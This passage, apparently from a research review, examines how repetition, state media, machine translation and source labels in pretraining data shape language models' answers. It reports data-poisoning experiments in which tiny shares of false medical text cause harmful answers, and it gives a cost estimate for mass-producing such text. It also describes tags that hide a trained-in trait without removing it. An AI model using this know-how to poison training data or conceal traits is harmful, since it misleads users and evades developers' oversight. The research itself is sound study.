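Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these shares puts controlled outlets at about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, and independent ones at about 0.22% and 0.01%. Most of the change therefore comes from the near-disappearance of public broadcasters.

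The controlled share rose in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers opting out of web crawls. They infer this from the page counts, but the timing fits the robots.txt evidence. The share of reputable news sites blocking CCBot rose from 5% in September 2023 to 33% in January 2024, and the controlled share of pages rose from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% during 2024.

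One objection is that the audit applies labels from 2025 to every year. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, which State Media Monitor moved from independent to controlled in 2025. The United States has more English state-media pages in the dataset than any other country, and 58.3% of them count as controlled under the 2025 labels, compared with none under the earlier ones. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 2022 labels and found a rise from 33% to 82%, so reclassification explains part of the 2025 level but little of the trend.

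A controlled outlet is not necessarily a low-quality source. Li and colleagues do not judge accuracy, and their controlled group includes Al Jazeera as well as RT. The same outlet may be reliable on the weather but misleading on a border dispute. For instance, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. After removing repeated web addresses, the researchers had 215,984 English articles from Russian controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1.

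Many other English-language media outlets cover Crimea, so the whole training corpus does not have that ratio. It comes closer to it on subjects that few other outlets cover. When the researchers sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained facts only from the Russian side. The next section covers how such text changes a model's answers.

### Languages with little text

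State media make up a tiny part of English text because there is so much other text, but they can be a main source in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, nearly 60% of the state media pages come from outlets labelled as controlled, and almost all the rest come from outlets with no label.

The Uyghur figure is high partly because FineWeb-2 has so few Uyghur pages. It has about 166,000, compared with 699 million in Russian, so 17.8% is only about 30,000 pages. Public broadcasters also supply a large share of the pages in some other languages, including 7.7% in Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and 6.8% in Māori. Li and colleagues class all of the state media in those two languages as independent. A high share therefore shows how much a language's data relies on a few outlets, and whether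 that is harmful depends on who runs them.

Machine-translated text makes up much of the rest. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated*, Thompson and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The poor quality of the translations suggested that machines had made them, and they accounted for a large part of all web text in the smaller languages. The material was also skewed in a way that suggested site owners were translating low-quality English pages in bulk.

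Wikipedia has the same problem in some languages, though developers generally treat it as one of their better sources. According to a September 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, many with machine translation. Wikipedia has since decided to close the edition. A developer who could not read Greenlandic would have had little reason to suspect these pages, because they looked like encyclopedia articles and were on a trusted domain. Translation software trained on them can pick up their errors, and people may then use that software to write more articles.

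Bulk translation could make the supplement example much worse. If the owners of the 34 mass-produced pages had them translated into Greenlandic, and nobody translated the six sound ones, every Greenlandic page on the subject would give the dose as 3 g. A model might still carry over the right dose from English, but most of the English pages give the wrong dose too.

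## The view that repetition decides what a model believes

Generated books, paper mills and blocked crawlers all change how many documents support each side of a question. On the view that repetition decides what a model believes, these counts matter most, because a model absorbs a claim in proportion to how often its training text repeats it, largely regardless of who wrote the text or whether the claim is true.

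### Counting the documents behind an answer

Researchers already suspected that models know common facts better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect across whole pretraining corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took trivia questions, identified the main person, place or thing in each question and in its answer, and counted the documents that mention both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention Dante and Florence. The search covered 2.1 terabytes of text and took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

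BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training corpus, and more than 55% of questions that had around 10,000. These document counts are rough. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

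People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test whether the documents caused the difference in models' accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had already got most of them wrong.

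The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) attributes the result to how training adjusts weights. Each time a fact appears, training moves the weights slightly towards it, so the expected adjustment is proportional to the fact's frequency in the corpus. Later text on other subjects often overwrites the adjustments for rare facts before they can build up. In the supplement example, training would push towards 3 g about 34 times for every six pushes towards 0.3 g, and later text might overwrite both.

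Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention the right answer and ignored any that contradict it. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model needs repetition to learn a fact, but it doesn't show that a model believes the more frequent of two competing claims.

### When a common word beats the correct one

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing a conflict. They had models complete statements such as "The capital of Canada is", and counted how often each possible answer appeared in the same document as the subject. In their example, which uses made-up counts, Canada appears with Toronto 246 times and with Ottawa 19 times, so a model that relies on these counts will answer Toronto.

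GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, made errors of this kind. It named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the correct answer was Nokia. In its training corpus, 5,167 documents mention Bell Labs and Google, and 1,744 mention Bell Labs and Nokia. It also gave France as the country of origin of the film *La Promesse*, which is from Belgium. The title appears with France 3,420 times and with Belgium 87 times.

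Kang and Choi also tried answering the questions from the co-occurrence counts alone, without a language model. From a list of suitable answers, they picked the one that appeared most often with the question's subject. This was right about 60% of the time, as good as GPT-J. Correct answers usually appear often with the subject, so relying on counts works well except when a wrong answer appears with it more often.

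When GPT-J was wrong, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did in 38% of cases, so most of its errors need another explanation. For the rarest facts the figure was 95%, partly because nearly any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a correct answer that almost never does. Still, GPT-J's wrong answers to these questions were far from random. On average they had a 26% probability of appearing with the subject, compared with 1% for the correct answers.

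The pattern persisted in larger models, including GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use counts from a public corpus because OpenAI does not release its training data. It also persisted after they trained models further on correct answers. Leaving the most common facts out of that extra training helped the models memorise the rare facts that remained, but did not help with rare facts outside it.

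The 5,167 documents mention both Google and Bell Labs, but they need not claim that Google owns Bell Labs. If models learn partly from mentions, a page warning readers not to take 3 g of the supplement also strengthens the link between the supplement and 3 g. Suppose someone adds ten pages that give the right dose and warn against the wrong one. The wrong dose's share falls from 85% to 68% if we count what the documents assert, but only to 73% if we count mentions.

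### What later work has changed

Later research has mostly refined these findings. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models represent knowledge in two forms, as statistics about which words appear together and as factual associations. When models learn new facts from a small amount of text, they tend to learn the statistics. A model could therefore complete "the daily dose is" with 3 g without having learned the dose as a fact. How often a claim is repeated may predict what a model will say better than it predicts what the model will use in reasoning.

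Researchers disagree about how much larger models help with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that they help, but slowly. If their trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives a smaller example of 10^15. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that larger models were mainly better at memorising popular facts and barely better on rare ones.

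These extrapolations start from models of 2022 or earlier, when the largest training runs used hundreds of billions of tokens. Recent runs use trillions, which should include more documents about rare subjects. But Kandpal and colleagues expected even a fivefold increase in data to help only a little. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* reports that models already trained on more data were not significantly better at acquiring and keeping new facts.

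Retrieval has made a bigger difference. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, the models no longer did badly on rare facts. But Wikipedia may have no article on an obscure supplement, and a search of the open web would probably return some of the 34 mass-produced pages. A later section covers what happens when a claim is repeated inside the prompt.

### Chinese state media in training data

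Trivia questions have undisputed answers, and errors in them are mostly accidental. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which an institution repeats its claims deliberately. In *State media control influences large language models*, they ran six studies, five of them on China, to trace text from government offices to the answers of commercial chatbots.

The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl. The researchers compared CulturaX with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a CulturaX document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article in either collection. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above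 the threshold and judged that in 86% and 95% of them, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

Over 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

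Waight and colleagues note that 1.64%, the share of documents containing state text, is about 41 times the share that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This overstates the difference, because they counted state text wherever it had been copied but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, so state text was about 12 times as common.

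Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten domains with the most matches included sites owned by the Communist Party and the government, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state articles, and many combined unrelated content. The researchers think more of the matches come from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from reprinted articles.

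In roughly seven out of eight cases, the web address would not identify the text as coming from the government or a news outlet, which affects what a model could learn about the source. The finding also shows that a lot of repeated text can survive deduplication, which CulturaX had already undergone, because a document that borrows two paragraphs and differs everywhere else isn't a near-copy.

The second study looked for signs that commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been trained on the same material. Waight and colleagues selected about 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the other ten. The five models, versions of GPT and Claude from 2023 and 2024, did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases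 from the rest of CulturaX.

The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones when the researchers checked how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. This counts against the objection that official language is so formulaic that anyone could guess how the phrases end. However, the researchers had chosen phrases that were likely to be memorised, so the 3% to 10% figure does not apply to state media as a whole. A model that can recite a slogan also does not necessarily treat it as true.

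### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued pretraining separate versions of it on three sets of Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the government, another on government-controlled but unscripted articles from the same pool of 46 newspapers, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated text removed. They then gave every version the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

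GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model that had not been trained on the extra Chinese text, and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. After 6,400 scripted examples, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The figure doesn't measure how far the answers moved, since a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

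Some answers did reverse. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and it still did after training on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

The 6,400 examples were at most 512 tokens each, so they totaled no more than 3.3 million tokens, compared with the two trillion Llama 2 had already been trained on. But the model was trained on them last, and recent text affects a model more than text from early in training. Its training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the effect of order and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, since they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

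The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when they changed how many weights the extra training could adjust. The effect was much weaker on questions about other countries. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. It shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so later training can offset some of what a model picks up from such text.

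### Asking commercial models in two languages

If state media influence commercial models in the same way, a question about China should get a more favourable answer when asked in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language to hide which prompt each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

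With a different set of questions and a language model as judge, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. When prompted in Chinese, some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had actually asked, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of these questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable.

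These comparisons cannot isolate state media as the cause. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to government scripts, and a company's post-training may work differently in different languages. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's World Press Freedom Index score.

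The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, so it is unlikely to be explained by speakers of some languages being more positive about governments in general. The pattern also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and mostly held with Chinese.

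The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. For example, critics there may write less because they fear punishment. The favourable share of the text would then rise even if the government published nothing more, which would still fit the view that models follow the most common text.

The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. On a companion site, Waight and colleagues repeat the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available when their paper came out in 2026. They again find memorised state phrases, more favourable answers in Chinese and the link with press freedom.

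### Small shares of false medical text

The closest experiment in medicine is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added varying amounts of false medical text to language models' training data and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where they worked, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

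A news account, Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, reports that just over 7% of answers were harmful at that level, including any that would have been harmful without the false text. The altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. The researchers estimated that doing the same to a version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100.

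Repetition could explain the result even at a share of 0.001%, because that is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. The paper's supplementary information counts medical terms in the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, and finds that the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A negligible part of the corpus can easily make up most of its text about one drug.

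This does not show that the 34 mass-produced supplement pages are enough to implant a claim. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or roughly 70,000 web pages of average length, which is about 2,000 times as many pages. Researchers disagree about whether the share of false documents matters or only their number. A later section discusses how many are needed.

### Why counting documents isn't enough

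All of these results fit the view that repetition matters a great deal, but the Llama experiment is evidence against the stricter view that only the number of documents matters. The scripted and unscripted sets each contained 41,517 articles, matched by broad topic, year and length, and the model was trained on equal amounts of each. It became more favourable to the government after training on the scripted articles.

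A difference in apparent credibility probably does not explain this. Both sets came from the same pool of newspapers, and readers generally can't tell that an article follows a script. But the researchers did not match the articles by newspaper, so the scripted set may contain more articles from official party papers.

A more likely explanation is that the scripted articles repeated the government's claims more often, or in more uniform words. The topics were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted article on local politics may well praise the leadership three times as often as an unscripted one. The scripted articles may also have made stronger claims. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because nobody counted how often each claim appeared in each set.

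A defender of the view can therefore count statements where the stricter version counts documents. This is reasonable, but it brings the view closer to the one that credits consistency, because identical wording is one way for documents to be consistent. Waight and colleagues themselves expect an institution to have the most influence under three conditions, only the first of which is purely about volume: it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

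How often a claim appears in the whole corpus also doesn't explain why models answer questions about the Communist Party differently in Chinese and in English. Repetition seems to count mainly within text that resembles the question, as the mathematics of the training loss would suggest. A claim can therefore be a small minority in the corpus as a whole and still dominate the answers in a particular language.

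Developers' choices matter as well. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China on 99% of their prompts, whether they asked in Chinese or English. The models differ in both training data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible. But a developer can evidently make a model lean one way in both languages, which would be hard to do by relying only on how often claims appear on the web.

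### What the view predicts for the supplement

On this view, a model that has learned from all 40 documents would answer 3 g 85% of the time and 0.3 g 15% of the time, matching the share of documents that give each dose. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that many models would learn less than that from so few documents. If a model recalled a dose from them only 30% of the time, for example, it would recall 3 g in about 26% of its answers and 0.3 g in 4% or 5%. The other 70% would be guesses, probably based on the doses of better-known supplements. A larger model would recall more and guess less, so it could give the wrong dose more often than a small one.

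On this view, the appearance of the documents should make no difference. The wrong dose's share would stay at 85% if the owners of the 34 pages added footnotes and the name of a university, or if the six sound documents moved from a forum to a pharmacology journal. Adding more sound documents would lower that share, even if they were all misspelt forum posts.

If repetition should be counted by statement rather than by page, a page that gives the wrong dose five times should do more damage than one that gives it once. Using the same wording across pages should also reinforce the error, unless it makes the pages so alike that deduplication removes most of them. Deduplication didn't do this to the state text in CulturaX because most of the pages that carried it had little else in common.

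## The view that models learn which sources to trust

On this view, what a model learns depends on a source's appearance and record of accuracy as well as on repetition. During training, the model learns which kinds of text tend to be reliable and then learns more from them. A sound document can therefore come to outweigh a mass-produced one without developers arranging it.

On this view, models learn which sources to trust because doing so lowers the training loss. Some documents make others easier to predict. An encyclopedia article on Cleopatra helps predict thousands of other pages that mention her, whereas a joke post about her helps predict almost none. A model that learned from the article and disregarded the post would therefore have a lower loss on the rest of the corpus. If the two kinds of text also look different, the model could learn from new documents that resemble the article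 and disregard those that resemble the post.

The gap in this argument is that each training step adjusts the weights only to predict the current text. The loss doesn't directly reward a model for learning from one document in a way that helps it predict another, so only experiments can show whether models learn to do this anyway.

### Random tags as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for the side effect while fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. Their dataset covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as what the person did and when they were born.

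The researchers replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz". They also wrote definitions that linked an alias to a name, in effect "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition included one of two tags, which stood for two different sources. The tags were also random strings, so any preference the model showed for one of them had to come from the fine-tuning.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions, questions and answers. For 1,000 people, the definitions had the reliable tag and agreed with the answers, so if a definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. For another 1,000, the definitions had the unreliable tag and named the wrong person. One might link abc to Socrates, while the answers described abc as someone who lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were always separate training examples, so the model could use a definition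 only by recalling it from its weights.

In the second stage, the training data contained definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, but no questions about them. This time the definitions with the unreliable tag were as correct as the others. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag.

The model predicted the definitions almost equally well with either tag, as measured by training loss, but it internalized the ones with the reliable tag more. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, though nobody had designed it to.

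The paper describes the differences as small but statistically significant, based on 20 repetitions with different random choices. The differences were larger when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, though it was less accurate on those questions overall.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. The difference in how much the model internalized definitions with each tag shrank as the tags became less informative, and vanished when each was right half the time. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted those false definitions. In this setting, a source's record outweighed direct evidence about a particular claim.

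### Conditions for the effect

The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. One reason may be that small models often lack the background knowledge the experiment requires, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. However, the researchers also found a weak effect in a much smaller network trained from scratch on a puzzle about numbers, so neither a large model nor earlier pretraining is necessary.

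The effect depended heavily on word order. In the standard definition, the tag came first, then the alias, then the name. When the researchers tried all six orders and asked directly for the name, they found the effect only in the two orders that ended with the name. The "reversal curse", a known weakness in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", explains why the effect was missing when the alias came after the name. It doesn't explain why the effect was also missing when the alias came first, then the name, then the tag.

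*Formality is Favored* reports a similar result for biographies of fictional people. The model's internal representations separated sources that tended to agree with other text from sources that did not, but only when the source's name came at the start rather than the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so a label at the end cannot affect how it processes the claim before it. This suggests that a journal's name at the top of a page may matter more than a list of references at the bottom, although both experiments used very short texts.

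One result remains unexplained. In the second stage, another 320 definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names behind these aliases, the model did better than it did for aliases with the reliable tag. If the first stage had only taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done about equally well with the new tag and the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. At the least, an unfamiliar source does not necessarily start at a disadvantage, which would help anyone who sets up a new site to promote a claim.

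Ordinary pretraining documents have no such tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that if models distinguish sources at all, they must rely mainly on superficial features of style. A later section covers how models rank named sources in a prompt.

### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. The first concerns gradients. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to predict that example better. If the gradient for a definition points in much the same direction as the gradient for a question about the same alias, then learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured this with

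A = average over aliases i, and over questions j about alias i, of cos(g(definition i), g(question i, j))

where g is the gradient of an example and cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They computed A for the second-stage aliases during the first stage, before the model had trained on any of those definitions. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

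The proposed cause is that training on small batches tends to produce weights for which the gradients of different batches agree. Aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions raises the loss less than doing so for unreliable definitions. This tendency should weaken as batches grow, and the effect did weaken, almost disappearing when each update used nearly the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy also fell overall, so the test is not conclusive.

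The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores definitions with the two tags slightly differently and learns to draw mainly on the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to identify which tag had accompanied an alias in training. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag but failed with the standard word order, and that failure suggests the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers. The researchers still think a version of selective retrieval in which the model retrieves only what it stored with the reliable tag, and otherwise gets noise, is plausible.

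If gradients explain the effect, the model stores little usable knowledge of the supplement dose given on a page that resembles unreliable text. But if retrieval explains it, the wrong dose is still in the weights, and later training could make the model use it again.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related question: how a model chooses an answer after it has learned conflicting claims. The paper begins with the many authors behind a pretraining corpus. These include the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which states that most studies suggest Covid vaccines are safe, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which claims that contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer.

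No author is right about everything, but reliable authors may resemble one another in style and in the facts they agree on. A model could group such authors into a "truthful persona" and unreliable ones into another persona. When asked a question, it would infer which persona fits the prompt and answer as that persona would.

One piece of evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Researchers put these questions to Alpaca, an open model trained to follow instructions, and used a linear probe on its internal activity to predict, before it began answering, whether each answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

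They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers, as judged by the researchers, rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut it to 7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise the share, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement.

However, TruthfulQA has patterns that a model can exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads from one subject to another is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

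Joshi and colleagues also tested where a persona could come from by training small models on arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Each equation began with a token for its author, and the authors differed in how often they used the true meanings. In the training data, three authors used all four operators and four other authors used only three of them. The researchers then tested how the model predicted each of those four would use the fourth operator.

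When two of the three fully observed authors were truthful on every operator, the model treated a truthful author as truthful on the unseen operator as well. When each of the three was instead truthful on a different pair of operators, the model gave mostly false answers even for the most truthful of the four authors. The model had seen true answers for every operator in both cases, but only the first case included a group of authors who were truthful on all of them.

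Linear probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author the equation named. They found the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with 24% to 48% for unrelated control answers. If large models work the same way, a model could store both supplement doses and choose between them according to the kind of writer the question suggests. The relative weight of the sound documents would then depend on how the question is worded.

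The arithmetic models had an explicit token for each author, which made the task much easier than it is with web pages. The researchers also don't know which features define the truthful persona in a large model. If formal language and citations are among the main features, a model could group machine-written herbal remedy books with pharmacology journals. *The Natural Healing Handbook*, with its invented endorsements from three apparent experts, would fit well in that group.

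### Source labels in pretraining

Developers could make it easier for models to learn which sources to trust by adding a source label, such as a web domain, to each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple version of this in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of invented people. They trained models from scratch and measured how many bits of information about those people the models stored per parameter.

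In the main comparison, one eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, each of whose facts appeared 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so that each appeared less than once on average. Adding the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20, even though they saw the useful biographies as often as before. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times instead of 100, the junk cut this knowledge by a factor of only 1.3.

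Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, even though the models were given no explanation of the token. With the token and 300 appearances per fact, the models stored as much as models trained on 100 appearances per fact without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if every document began with its domain, a model could identify on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

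But the useful biographies differed from the junk because their facts recurred, not because they were more accurate. Both described people who did not exist, and neither contradicted the other. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to prioritise sources whose claims appear repeatedly. Mass-produced pages that all give the same dose would also meet that standard.

Another result suggests that varied junk takes up more of a model's capacity than repetitive junk. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm to the useful knowledge. Likewise, 34 pages repeating one wrong dose would hardly interfere with what a model learns about other subjects. The danger is that they contradict the six sound documents on the same subject, and the experiment didn't test that kind of conflict.

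Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the model had to predict only the text after it. The last 10% used ordinary documents so that the model would also work without labels.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. Without labels, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three corpora.

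The ten tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning. TruthfulQA is the closest to the question here, and the labelled model scored 38.5% on it, against 35.2% for the unlabelled one. Models trained without labels on more text, or on better-selected text, scored 37.8%, so most of the labelled model's gain may have little to do with sources.

Labels had a clearer effect when the researchers put them before a question. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had evidently linked domains with different kinds of answers. An invented domain, factquizmaster.com, also raised scores, so a name that sounded authoritative was enough. This is useful for steering a model, but it also suggests that a bad source could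 easily get the same effect with such a name.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore benefited during training from labels that grouped documents by source, even when the labels had no meaning. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or that it may have organised its knowledge better without learning anything about quality. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first supports the view.

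### When labels don't help

Later experiments give some reason to prefer the second explanation. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label and found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores gave no clear benefit. If labels helped mainly by marking which text to trust, quality scores should be among the most useful labels. However, a model may already be able to infer quality from the text, in which case a score would add nothing.

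Studies also disagree about which part of the address helps. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that domains help less than full addresses. The domain usually indicates a page's format and quality, and the rest of the address usually its topic, so some of the benefit probably comes from knowing what a document is about. Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference, with averages of 56.7% for domains and 56.8% for full addresses.

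Labels can even make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Five choices determined the rules for each string, and labels could reveal none, some or all of these choices. Regardless of how much the labels revealed, half of the training strings were unlabelled, as were the strings in the main tests.

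The researchers gave each model the start of a string and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically. Given five symbols, models trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, those trained with three of the five labels succeeded 7% of the time, and those trained with all five never succeeded. Given ten symbols, the figures were 83%, 88% and 74%. The models trained with labels had relied on them, so they were worse at working out the rules from a short opening. Labels also didn't significantly reduce average prediction loss unless the test strings had them too.

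Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on real text: web addresses produced gains only with longer prompts. This is a problem in the supplement example, because "What is the daily dose?" is short and gives little sign of what kind of source the answer should come from. A model trained with labels might distinguish the handbook from the shop page when reading them, yet fail to favour the handbook when a user asks a plain question.

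Training on labelled text can also make a model's knowledge depend on the labels being present. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled text averaged just 50.3% when tested without labels, which is why they ended training with ordinary documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it on documents designed to give it an unusual trait. In one set-up, adding a tag to those documents cut the score for how strongly it showed the trait from 41.2 to 11.6. The score rose to 54.2 when they multiplied the weight changes from that training by 1.5, so the tag had made the trait harder to see without removing it.

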